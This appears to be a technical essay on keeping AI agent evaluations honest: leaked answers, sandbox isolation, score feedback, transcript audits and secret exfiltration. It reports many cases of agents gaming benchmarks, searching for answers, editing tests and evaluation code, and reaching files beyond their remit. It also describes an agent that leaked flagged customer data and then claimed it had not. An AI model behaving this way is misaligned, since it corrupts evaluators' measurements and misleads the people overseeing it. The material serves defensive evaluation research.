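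The error, q(1 − s), is largest for weak agents and hard tasks. In the three-query version of the lamp experiment, a leak in 1% of runs would raise the best possible success rate from 0.8% to 1.8%. A leak that barely changes the score on an easy benchmark can therefore account for most of the successes on a hard one. This matters because evaluators often care most about the first few successes on a hard task.

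If the laboratory knew q, it could recover the true rate as s = (r − q)/(1 − q). But it rarely knows q, and the correction also assumes independence.

How much leaks distort a comparison between agents depends on how often each agent finds them. Suppose two agents have true success rates of 30% and 50%. If both find a leak in 10% of runs, their reported rates are 37% and 55%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. If the stronger agent instead finds one in 30% of its runs, its reported rate rises to 65% and the gap grows to 28 points. Someone comparing two generations of a model would mistake part of that gap for progress. If the weaker agent found a leak in 30% of its runs and the stronger one found none, the weaker agent would score higher, 51% to 50%.

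### Why deleting the leaked runs can mislead

Finding and deleting the leaked runs may repair the result, depending on how the agent would have done in those runs without the leak. The table shows the reported rate for a hundred runs with a true success rate of 30% and ten leaks.

| Which ten runs leak | Count leaks as passes | Count leaks as failures | Delete leaked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative sample | 37% | 27% | 30% |
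| Runs the agent would have failed | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| Runs the agent would have passed | 30% | 20% | 22% |

Deleting the runs in which the agent found a leaked rule or scorer gives an accurate score only if those runs are representative of all its runs. If the agent looks for the answer after getting stuck, the deleted runs will mostly be ones it would have failed, so deleting them inflates its score. Counting them as failures is correct in that case. If the agent has to do most of the work legitimately before it comes across the leak, deleting those runs and counting them as failures both underrate it.

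If the laboratory has found every leaked run, the true pass rate lies between the rate with leaked runs counted as failures and the rate with them counted as passes. Reporting both rates is more honest than choosing one, and the difference between them is the leak rate.

That distance can be very large on other scales. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. Research & Development World reported a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours when they were counted as successes. Deleting the attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13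 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, deleting the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that evaluators may be able to discard the runs affected by cheating if there are few of them, and could otherwise build a check into the scoring that marks them as failures. This is sensible, since discarding runs or failing them hardly changes the result when cheating is rare. If a laboratory has the resources, though, closing the leak and repeating the runs is better than either, because evaluators can then observe what the agent does without the leak instead of assuming it.

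### What the studies count as cheating

The value of q is a × u, where a is the share of runs in which a shortcut is open and u is the share of those runs in which the agent successfully uses it. The available studies measure different parts of this product, and their rates are not comparable.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report on CAISI's search of its own past evaluations, where shortcuts were open only by accident. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, deliberately opened and closed shortcuts. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, left one open in every run. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tried to close every shortcut and recorded which agents looked for one.

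| Study | What counts as cheating | Was a shortcut open? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | A successful solution by an unintended route | Sometimes, by accident | 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on benchmark and type of cheating |
| Atinafu and Cohen | Changing the evaluation code, or reading held-out data during training | Varied by design | Attempts to change the evaluation in about 50% of unscripted runs, and no attempts to read held-out data |
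| Chen and colleagues | Using visible evaluation labels as a shortcut in at least one round | Always | 403 of 1,326 runs (30.4%) |
| Gui | Searching for the answer, successfully or not | No, as far as the design could ensure | Attempts by nearly every model, with no overall rate |

#### CAISI's past evaluations

CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they implemented it, so that the solution undermines the measurement. Under this definition, a model can cheat without intending to. CAISI used a language model to search the logs for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. The search may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

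On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges with a secret string as the answer, agents found the answer online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix past bugs in real software, they looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. The 4.8% figure comes from an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular vulnerability, and where several agents produced the required effect without exploiting that vulnerability.

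These rates pool several models, but the formula uses a separate rate for each model. CAISI found five cases of gamed tests on SWE-bench Verified, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks. Its rate was therefore 1.0%, five times the pooled rate, and the other four models had no cases.

CAISI's figures also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Gui cites a 2026 analysis by the code editor company Cursor, which found that one frontier model had retrieved most of its successful fixes rather than working them out. When Cursor blocked access to the later code and the web, the model's score fell substantially.

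Failed attempts were much more common than successes in CAISI's logs. All fourteen models with results for this behaviour tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench challenge, and none guessed correctly. Five of these models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scorer restores the test files before grading.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same willingness in newer models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. AISI counted shortcuts and workarounds as well as forbidden actions. It reviews the transcripts by hand and knows of no cheating that escaped detection in its published results. If that is right, the 14.1% measures how often the model tried to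 cheat, not how much its published score was inflated.

#### Tampering and leakage as separate failures

Atinafu and Cohen gave agents three machine-learning tasks in which the training data, test data and scoring code were all in the workspace. They compared four arrangements: no protection, a scorer outside the agent's control, a block on reading the test data during training, and both protections.

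The first tests used scripted attacks, with 120 runs per arrangement for each of two models. With the outside scorer, tampering never succeeded but leakage always did. The block on test data had the opposite result, and only the combination stopped both. Because the scripts were designed to succeed wherever they could, the 100% rates don't measure how often agents cheat, but they show that neither control can replace the other.

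Without a script, the agents tried to change the evaluation in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. This is weak evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both very small, and the 50% figure combines two agent designs, so the rate for each may have been different. The file log could also miss reads by programs that the agent's code started, so some attempts to read the test data may have gone unrecorded.

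Protection added about 2% to the median running time when the agent changed nothing. With active agents, scoring outside their control added 25–31%, partly because the agents triggered more evaluations.

#### When the labels are in plain view

Chen and colleagues adapted 34 machine-learning competitions. Each workspace contained a public evaluation file with the correct labels, while a private set stayed hidden. After each of up to thirty rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and pressed for a better one. Chen and colleagues included the labels deliberately, so these runs measure how often agents take a shortcut under pressure, not how often real evaluations contain one.

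The paper gives its main result, the number of exploitative runs, as 403 in the abstract and results section but 462 in the conclusion. The lower figure fits the rest of the data better. The reported rates for the GPT and Claude models, 61.0% and 27.3%, imply about 388 exploitative runs. A total of 403 leaves 15 for the four remaining models, which Chen and colleagues describe as rarely exploiting the labels. A total of 462 would mean those models did so in 18% of their runs.

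A small pilot found inflated public scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts at predicting categories from census data. In all ten runs the public score reached 100%, while accuracy on the private examples stayed near 81%.

More capable agents exploited the public labels more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the thirteen agents by their scores on the private data and compared that ranking with how often each agent exploited the labels. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. If real leaks follow this pattern, they exaggerate the advantage of stronger models. But the thirteen models come from only four families, so they provide few independent data points, and part of the correlation may reflect how each company trains its models.

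The 403 is probably an undercount. A language model judged the runs, and in a comparison with human judgements it missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised 2 false alarms among 214 items.

In a follow-up test, an explicit instruction not to use the labels reduced exploitation from all twelve runs to one (8.3%), though twelve runs per condition is a small sample. Chen and colleagues recommend such instructions as a practical defence. *Benchmark Contamination* does not count them as a control, because the integrity of an evaluation can't depend on whether the system under test obeys. Both positions make sense. The instruction is easy to add and makes the rules clear, but a laboratory that relies on it is assuming the system will obey when it ought to be testing that.

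#### Looking for an answer that isn't there

Gui tested eight models on twenty programming tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed later versions of the code from it. Even so, on 18 of the 20 tasks at least one model looked for later code, for deleted data or for files outside the project. Models usually began searching after honest work had stalled, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. Because the searches were concentrated where agents were struggling, deleting leaked runs would inflate an agent's score.

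The results probably overstate how often agents search on ordinary tasks, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke searching. Some of the flagged behaviour is also ambiguous: Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only for inspecting the installed packages on a task about a build failure, which Gui considers normal engineering. The study includes no OpenAI models because they were incompatible with the harness.

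Gui counts recalling a fix from training as honest work. That is reasonable in a study of what agents do inside a sandbox, but a run that counts as honest can still be contaminated, because an agent that remembers the official fix hasn't shown that it could have worked one out.

Gui concludes that the models learned the habit of searching in training environments that leaked their answers. This seems plausible, and it fits OpenAI's admission about its own training. But the transcripts show only what the models did, and a resourceful agent might search everywhere it can without having learned that searching works.

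### Why leakage is hard to undo

An operator can revoke a leaked API key and issue a new one, but replacing a leaked benchmark answer requires a new task. Scores from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

Even removing the leaked copy is harder than it looks. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU code, which left correct answers in GPU memory where agents could obtain them. Gui notes that deleting a branch from a code repository removes only the pointer to the later versions and leaves their contents in storage until a separate clean-up. The transcript of a leaked run is another copy, since it contains whatever the agent read. If runs share a cache or log directory, one leak can spread to other runs, which also breaks the assumption that leaks are independent.

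Once an answer is online, it can affect a run in two ways. An agent with network access can look it up, even if its model finished training before the benchmark was published. NIST cites a Scale AI experiment that caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. The answer can also enter the training data of later models. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional 2024 benchmark on which an agent trained in 2026 scores considerably higher because its training data includes the published fixes. They don't measure this effect, but it is why cutting off the network doesn't repair an old leak.

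Openness therefore has a drawback, and CAISI suggests that developers consider sharing solutions only on request. It also describes how published SWE-bench transcripts let users later assess how a leak in the code history had affected the leaderboard. Without transcripts, nobody could have separated the affected results from the clean ones. Publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, as CAISI proposes, is a reasonable compromise for a fixed benchmark.

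The rule experiment largely avoids this trade-off because the laboratory draws a new rule for each run. It can publish the complete log afterwards without giving future agents a reusable answer. The log can't restore a result that a leak has spoiled, but it may show which run to repeat. *Benchmark Contamination* calls for such a record with every reported score, because a benchmark's author cannot know what a particular agent will access in somebody else's sandbox.

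## How is a hidden rule kept from the agent?

Drawing a new rule for each run makes copies of old rules useless. But the current rule is still in the oracle's memory while the agent sends queries and reads the answers. The laboratory therefore needs a definition of secrecy that lets the agent receive those answers but no other information about the rule.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as *noninterfering* with another if the first group's actions have no effect on what the second can see. In the rule experiment, the laboratory's choice of rule corresponds to the first group's actions, and the agent corresponds to the second group. Strict noninterference would require the agent to see the same things whichever rule the laboratory chose. The oracle would then be useless because its answers could not depend on the rule, so the definition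 needs an exception for those answers.

Let a be a fixed sequence of actions by the agent, including its queries. Let O(r, a) be the oracle's answers when the rule is r, and let V(r, a) be everything the agent can observe, down to the dates on files. The requirement is:

if O(r, a) = O(r′, a), then V(r, a) = V(r′, a), for all rules r and r′ and every sequence a

If two rules give the same answers to the agent's queries, everything else the agent can see must also be the same under both rules. If the laboratory also draws the rule at random, all the rules that fit the answers remain equally likely from the agent's point of view. Three queries leave 128 possible rules if none of the answers can be worked out from the others.

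### Testing by swapping the rule

This definition gives the laboratory a direct test. For example, a script lights lamps 1 and 3, then lamp 5 alone, then lamps 1 and 2. The oracle answers yes, no, no whether the rule consists of lamps 1 and 2 or lamps 3 and 4. The laboratory runs the script once under each rule, records everything the script can read, and compares the two records. Any difference caused by the rule is a leak.

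A script works better here than a live agent, because a language model may choose different actions on each run. The script should also make no queries. All 1,024 rules are then interchangeable, and the sandbox should look the same under each of them.

Some differences are harmless, such as clock times and process numbers. It is safer to fix the clock and explain every difference that remains than to run the script twice with the same rule and ignore whatever changes, which can hide a leak. Suppose the oracle computes the rule from a random seed, and the seed ends up in a log that the agent can read. Two runs with the same rule will usually have different seeds, so the laboratory would dismiss the seed as noise, even though it determines the rule. The oracle should also draw the rules as it does in a real run, because if an operator types them in, there is no seed to leak and the test would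 miss the problem.

Swapping the hidden rule once is not enough to detect a leak reliably. If a leak reveals only whether lamp 1 belongs to the rule, two rules drawn at random will differ on that point about half the time. Ten random pairs would all miss the leak with a probability of about 0.1%. A leak that affects only a few rules takes many more pairs to detect.

The swap test also can't detect anything that stays the same when the rule changes. For example, the forgotten note in the workspace template names the same rule whichever one the oracle holds, so the two records match. The same is true of an answer the model memorised in training. Both can spoil a benchmark with fixed tasks but are harmless if the laboratory draws the rule at random.

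For the rule experiment, the comparison should cover at least these places:

| Place | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Mounted files | Names, sizes, dates and contents, including logs and caches |
| Version history | Old revisions and deleted branches as well as the current files |
| Process arguments | The command line of every process visible from the sandbox |
| Environment variables | Everything the agent's processes inherit from the harness |
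| API responses | The complete response, including headers and error messages |
| Task names | The names of runs, directories and containers |
| The web | A swap can't test this, so search for published copies and block access |

### The ARC-AGI-3 harness

An agent may be able to look up the answer to a task from its name alone. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a harness designed to prevent this. The harness runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent takes compared with human players, so experimenting can lower it.

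Rodionov's early development harnesses exposed enough information for an agent to identify the game, search the web, or start a second copy of the game client as an unscored simulator. His earlier experiments included one clear case of an agent accessing information it wasn't meant to have and one apparent case of an agent starting a second client.

A second client is a leak even if it doesn't directly reveal an answer, because it lets the agent run experiments that don't count against its original query limit. In the three-query version of the rule experiment, a second oracle with the same rule would raise the agent's best chance of success from 0.8% to 6.3%, even though neither oracle would exceed its own limit.

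The current harness runs the agent in an isolated container. Rodionov removed the game's identifier and every mention of ARC from the files, process arguments, environment variables and API responses that the agent can see. The agent has no web search or general internet access, and a separate proxy allows traffic only to the services that the agent software needs. The game server rejects a second client. Rodionov used no results from the vulnerable setups in the study, so he did not have to guess which runs had benefited from the vulnerabilities.

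He describes these measures as "engineering controls, not a formal security proof". They close the routes that his audit found, whereas a proof would have to cover every possible sequence of actions, including those nobody has thought of. He names one remaining risk, that the agent might alter its own software to restore a disabled function, but he has not seen this happen. The agent did sometimes reset a game despite the harness's instructions not to, so instructions alone would not have been a safe substitute for these controls.

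The harness also can't remove what a model remembers. OpenAI released two of the tested models, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol, after the public games appeared. Hiding the names gives a model fewer cues, but it may still recognise a game by its appearance. In one configuration, gpt-5.6-sol completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov concludes only that the model has saturated the public games, since a broader conclusion would require a test on unseen ones.

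### Separate files and separate containers

The simplest design separates the files the agent may see from those used only for evaluation. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this design when they asked agents to reproduce 85 published claims. For each task, the harness copies the visible files into a temporary sandbox, where the agent works. An expert's step-by-step procedure for reproducing the claim stays outside, and a separate evaluator agent later receives it with the record of the run. Huang and colleagues also removed links that might lead to a solution, although they had not seen an agent follow one.

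This design requires little beyond sorting and copying. The sorting has to be right, however, and the sandbox still has to stop processes from reading the original, because making a copy does not prevent that.

Sorting also can't hide an answer that the agent needs to see. The agents received the paper containing the claim and could work backwards from its result. The evaluator found circular reasoning in 4.7% to 22.4% of runs, depending on the agent. This label includes copying values from the paper and tuning parameters to match it. The evaluator's labels agreed only moderately with those of human experts, so the rates are rough. The evaluator grades the method as well as the number, which is the sensible defence.

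Separation is harder when a program must use data that the agent may not read. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents 37 physics tasks built around virtual instruments that replay recorded measurements. The agent is supposed to obtain its data by operating the instruments, and may not open the raw data, the task specification or the grading rubric.

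In some runs, the hidden task files were in one container with the instrument server, and the agent was in another. The kernel controls which directories each container can see, so the agent could not open the files directly. Its only possible route to them was through the server's tools, which Cai and colleagues designed not to return them. In the remaining runs, a guard inside the notebook software checked which code was trying to read a file, and allowed the instrument's code but blocked the agent's. Cai and colleagues call this guard "best-effort". Unlike the kernel, it runs in the same process as the code it is meant to restrict.

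The stronger design requires a second container for each run and an interface narrow enough to check. Its remaining risk is that a tool in that interface could return too much and leak the answers. The guard is presumably easier to add to an existing notebook, but its weakness limits any claim about all 1,850 runs because, as Singh and colleagues argue, a claim can be no stronger than its weakest support.

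Another experiment in the same study shows roughly how much a breach would help an agent. Cai and colleagues gave agents clean reference data and removed the instruments. The share of analysis criteria the agents satisfied rose by 26 percentage points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 46% to 79%. An agent that got past the guard in an ordinary run would probably gain less from the data, because it would still have to deal with the instruments, but it might also find the rubric.

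Cai and colleagues plan to publish the rubrics, the raw data and any reference answers. Once these are public, a separate container will not be enough to hide them from an agent with web access.

### Bringing in the tests after the agent has stopped

An agent can't read tests that aren't in its environment while it works. Tencent WorkBuddy Bench and Terminal Bench use this principle, and *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that build other agents for business tasks. The builder works in an environment with development data. After it submits its product, the benchmark starts a second environment with the same structure but different data, and tests the product there. For the slide-generation task, the ten test samples stay on the host and never enter the builder's environment.

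If the builder never sees the evaluation environment, good work may fail because it doesn't fit that environment. All seven models produced some submissions that failed the interface or execution checks. In about 10% of builds with the benchmark's own harness, exact field names were lost when one part of the harness handed work to another. The people who attempted the same tasks for comparison could run a conformance test, which checked that their product would connect to the evaluation. Such a test is a remedy that has little downside as long as it reveals only the format.

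Delivering material late doesn't protect it if it is already public. In the customer-records task, 30 of the 50 test questions and their answers come from CRMArena, an older public benchmark.

Delivering the tests late also doesn't help if the agent has already altered the environment in which they will run. *Avalon-M1* therefore trusts nothing inside the sandbox. It has to be this strict because up to nine agents share files and can read each other's complete records, so an answer that reaches one agent can reach all of them. Training gives every agent in the group the same credit for the result, so a reward earned with a leaked answer would also reinforce the behaviour of agents that never saw it.

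The drawback is that the reference answers need an outside server, which becomes part of the trusted base. Some risk remains even if the server leaks nothing, because an agent may not need the reference answers. *Avalon-M1* lists reference leakage separately from solutions that agents could recover from the environment, and it also lists lookup tables and constant answers that earn a score.

### Fresh machines and void runs

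In *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a project by Alibaba, the agent gets a running application and has to build its own version. The agent may freely use the application as an oracle, but the application's source code and the tests are hidden. The developers generate the tests from the application's behaviour, have people review them, and freeze them before any agent is graded. Evaluation starts on a fresh instance of the platform, so nothing carries over from the agent's session unless the evaluators install it.

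This requires human review of every test and an isolated machine for each run, which can last up to 20 hours. The main gap is that the developers withhold the original implementation only "where the platform permits". On other platforms, an agent might copy code instead of working out the behaviour, so reporting those platforms separately would be safer. There is little sign that the tests themselves leaked. A wholesale leak would probably have let agents pass every test on more tasks, but GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score (58.1%), passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of the 250 tasks.

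Even a fresh machine may contain the wrong files, so the laboratory needs a plan for failed isolation checks. If a check fails before the agent starts, the laboratory can void the run and start again without distorting the score, because there is no result yet. If it fails during or after the run, voiding only that run could bias the score, as deleting leaked runs can.

Rodionov faced a similar problem with crashes. Agents that struggle take longer, so their games are more likely to be interrupted, and repeating only the interrupted games would tend to remove low scores. His rule was to repeat all 25 games if any one failed beyond recovery. He applied it once, after the host rebooted, and discarded the games that had already finished. At the study's average of about six hours per game, a full repeat takes roughly 150 hours of agent time.

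The same policy would suit an isolation failure discovered late, provided that the laboratory closes the leak before repeating the block. If it leaves the leak open and repeats the block until no leak turns up, it keeps only the blocks in which the agent happened not to find the leak.

### What the score gives away

Even a perfectly isolated scorer gives the agent information about the rule if the agent can submit more than once. If each submission can receive one of m answers, the agent can tell at most mᵏ rules apart after k submissions. Telling 1,024 rules apart takes at least ten pass/fail answers, but two whole-number scores from 0 to 100 may be enough, because they allow 101² = 10,201 combinations.

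These are minimum numbers, and an agent may need more. The form of the feedback makes a large difference:

| Feedback on each submission | Possible sequences after k submissions | Minimum k to separate 1,024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong for one complete guess, stopping at the first success | k + 1 | 1,023 |
| Yes or no to any question about the rule | 2ᵏ | 10 |
| Number of lamps classified correctly, from 0 to 10 | 11ᵏ | 3 |
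| A score from 0 to 100 | 101ᵏ | 2 |
| The best score so far, in steps of ten points | (k + 10)! / (k! 10!) | 5 |

The oracle's answers and the scorer's feedback have to be counted together, because the feedback can make the query limit almost useless. In the three-query version, the oracle can produce eight sequences of answers. One practice submission that returns a whole-number score from 0 to 100 raises the number of possible outcomes to 8 × 101 = 808, and the upper bound on the agent's chance of success rises from 0.8% to 79%.

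The bottom row of the table resembles the method that *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and see scores computed on hidden data. A team can use those scores to climb an ordinary leaderboard without getting any better at the task. The Ladder stores the best score shown so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the team sees the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the team sees the old score again and learns only that it hasn't improved enough.

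With steps of ten points, a hundred submissions can produce at most about 47 trillion sequences, or 45 bits of information. Ordinary scores from 0 to 100 could carry 666 bits. Blum and Hardt's guarantee rests on this kind of counting. With n hidden examples, k submissions and a suitable step, the announced best score is very likely to be within an error of this order of the true best:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

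The true best is the best performance that any submission so far would achieve on new data from the same source. The guarantee holds even if the team chooses each submission in response to earlier scores. The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so extra submissions do little harm if there are enough hidden examples.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) offers a more general method. An analyst has training data and asks questions about a hidden set, called the holdout. For each question, the method compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If they roughly agree, the analyst receives the training answer, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they don't, the analyst receives the holdout answer with random noise added, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget.

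With high probability, the answers stay close to the true values for the wider population. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit the training data too often. Once the budget for overfitting is used up, the laboratory needs a new holdout.

Both methods guarantee an accurate estimate of performance on new data if there are many hidden examples, but neither keeps one particular rule secret. The rule experiment has only one rule, and five announcements from a Ladder could in principle reveal it, so it is better to return nothing until the final submission. The Ladder makes more sense for a benchmark that has thousands of test cases and users who expect a running score.

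Withholding the score may also lead an agent to stop improving its work too early. The builders in *AppSci-Bench* got no feedback from the hidden evaluation, so they wrote their own tests to improve their products, with a median of only 7.5 samples. In 86 of 132 builds, the product soon had a near-perfect score on these tests. In the 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that Srivastava and colleagues examined more closely, the model's own grades rose by 16.9 points on average, while the hidden score rose by 3.2. When an agent receives no score, its result therefore partly measures how well it can test its own work.

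### Searching the transcripts for leaks

The swap test covers only the actions in its script, and a live agent may try others, so the laboratory should also read its agents' transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested whether language models can do this. Their scanners look for four kinds of flaw, including access to the answer, and human reviewers graded a sample of the same transcripts.

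In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, the scanners found that the answer was often in the plotting code or a results file, so an agent could report it without running the analysis. One agent was supposed to run three scripts and read the labels off the resulting plot, but it took them from the third script's source code. In SWE-bench Verified, the scanners found the familiar leak through later versions of the code, and also found task descriptions that spelled out the solution. Cleaning up the sandbox would not fix these descriptions, because the leak is in the task itself.

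The scanners also missed leaks and raised many false alarms. These are the results for access to the answer, based on 1,081 scanned transcripts, of which people checked 333:

| Scanner | Share of leaks found | Share of clean transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| Flag if either model does | 75% | 80% |

If a leak affected 10 runs in 1,000, GPT-5.4 would at these rates flag 7 of them, along with about 158 clean runs. The number of automated hits is therefore a poor estimate of the number of leaks until somebody has read the flagged transcripts. The count is misleading on CVE-Bench, for example, where the scanners flagged almost every transcript, probably because the task is to break into software and obtain information that is normally off limits.

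Human review isn't a perfect standard either. The reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts, which may have made the two agree more than they otherwise would have. Some cases were also unclear in principle. In one CVE-Bench run, the model appeared to remember a secret key from its training data and used it to pass. Neither the scanners nor the reviewer could classify this as a leak or as legitimate use of public knowledge. The laboratory has to settle such questions when it defines the hidden rule, before anyone reads the transcripts.

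An audit that finds no leaks is stronger evidence when it covers more transcripts. If leaks affect a share p of runs and the reader recognises a share s of them, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is (1 − ps)ⁿ. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a leak rate of 5% takes about 75 transcripts for human readers who catch 80% of leaks, and about 120 for a scanner that catches half. For a leak rate of 1%, the same formula gives about 600 transcripts for the scanner, so an audit of 100 could easily miss the leaks.

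## How can secrets leave the sandbox?

The sandbox must keep out the hidden rule and prevent the host's secrets from leaving. A secret here is any information whose disclosure would harm the operators or people who rely on them.

A sandbox can leak credentials, such as passwords and API keys, which let whoever holds them act in somebody else's name. It can also leak private files, such as source code and personal records, and data from other jobs that share the same machines or ran earlier. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that a long-running sandbox can accumulate credentials and proprietary code from previous projects. Leaks can also reveal who runs the experiment, on what infrastructure, and what else they are working on. Nobody can revoke a leaked name or medical record as they could a key.

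### Access and a route out

Exfiltration requires something in the sandbox with access to the secret and a route out for the data. A defence can remove either. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, does both. One measure puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. A stronger one keeps the secrets on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no secrets to send out.

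Using two defences protects against a mistake in either one. If each fails in 1% of runs and the failures are independent, both fail in one run in 10,000. But failures often share a cause. If one wrong setting disables both defences in one run in 1,000, that setting accounts for most of the remaining risk.

Secrets can leave the sandbox in the agent's output as well as over the network connection. The harness sends this output to the model provider, and the operators may publish the transcript. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key pasted into a prompt spreads to conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, each of which has its own readers.

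The workspace may also contain secrets nobody knows about. The security company GitGuardian, cited by Kenney and colleagues, scanned 69.6 million public code repositories and found at least one hard-coded secret in 4.61% of them. That doesn't show how many of the secrets still worked, but it is a good reason to search a repository for secrets before giving it to an agent.

### What an agent can learn about its operator

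AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and prompted it to learn as much as it could about its deployment. At first, AISI blocked all external network access except through internal proxies to language models.

The agent worked out:

- the name of the institute;
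- the full name of an employee who operated the system;
- the cloud provider and the specific hardware;
- how the institute routes and authenticates its calls to language models;
- a timeline of the institute's research themes, based on the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models.

After each round of prompting, AISI tried to harden the sandbox, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same information. One change assumed that the agent's traffic would go through a proxy that concealed AISI's identity, but that assumption failed and the agent identified AISI again.

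The prompt asked for this information, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with another task would look for it. It also demonstrates only access, not exfiltration. AISI is concerned about exfiltration because many of its evaluations let agents contact outside services. An agent could include what it has learned in a request to one of these services, either because of a planted instruction or through its own reasoning.

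The swap test for hidden rules can also help here. The operators could build the same sandbox under two invented organisation names and compare everything a script can read. This would catch names in settings and certificates, but not clues that stay the same in both versions, such as the hardware. AISI notes that an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test, so removing every clue could backfire. For facts about the operator, closing the routes out of the sandbox therefore looks more dependable than trying to hide everything.

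### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also disclose secrets while doing its job. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The twelve tasks include welcoming new employees, handling refunds and moving software settings to a public repository. No attacker is involved. The evaluation covers five types of risk:

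- **Data awareness:** the agent fails to recognise or protect sensitive information, such as a password.
- **Audience awareness:** it gives information to the wrong people.
- **Policy compliance:** it breaks an explicit rule about handling data.
- **Data minimisation:** it retrieves or passes on more than the task requires.
- **Access-boundary awareness:** it consults records or systems outside its task.

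Each institute designed six tasks and built its own test system. Each ran the same three models ten times on each of the twelve tasks, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model simulated the user and judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion.

| Tasks designed by | Tests run by | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
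| Singapore | Singapore | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore | Korea | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Korea | Singapore | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| Korea | Korea | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

These figures include mistakes that leaked nothing. The agents missed at least one safety criterion in 287 of the 678 runs with a usable result, or 42%.

The results look much better for individual safety criteria, of which agents met between 80.2% and 100%, depending on the model and test system. (The paper gives the minimum as 80.0%, but the counts for that entry work out to 85.2%.) Small failure rates add up over a task. An agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time meets all ten in only 35% of runs.

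Baek and colleagues found that agents usually recognised obvious secrets, such as passwords, but did worse when the user pressed them or the context was less clear. In one task, a pushy customer asked for confidential supplier details. In Singapore's tests, two models completed this task correctly every time but never had a fully safe run. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, revealed them to the customer, and then reported that it hadn't. Operators should therefore check what the agent sent instead of relying on its own report.

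The rates depend heavily on the test system, so they are not estimates of how often office agents leak data in general. Model B met every criterion in 58.3% of runs when Singapore ran its own tasks, but in only 35.0% when Korea ran the same tasks.

Blocking unknown destinations wouldn't have prevented most of these leaks, because the agents used email and messaging tools that the tasks required. Giving the agent less information is a better remedy. In the refund task, for example, ordinary software could check the risk flag and report to the agent only that a supervisor must handle the request.

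### Keeping credentials outside

Credentials are easier to withhold than customer records, because an agent can use a service without seeing the key. The agent sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox. Like Airlock's supervising machine, the proxy checks the request against a policy and adds the real key before forwarding it. The response comes back through the proxy.

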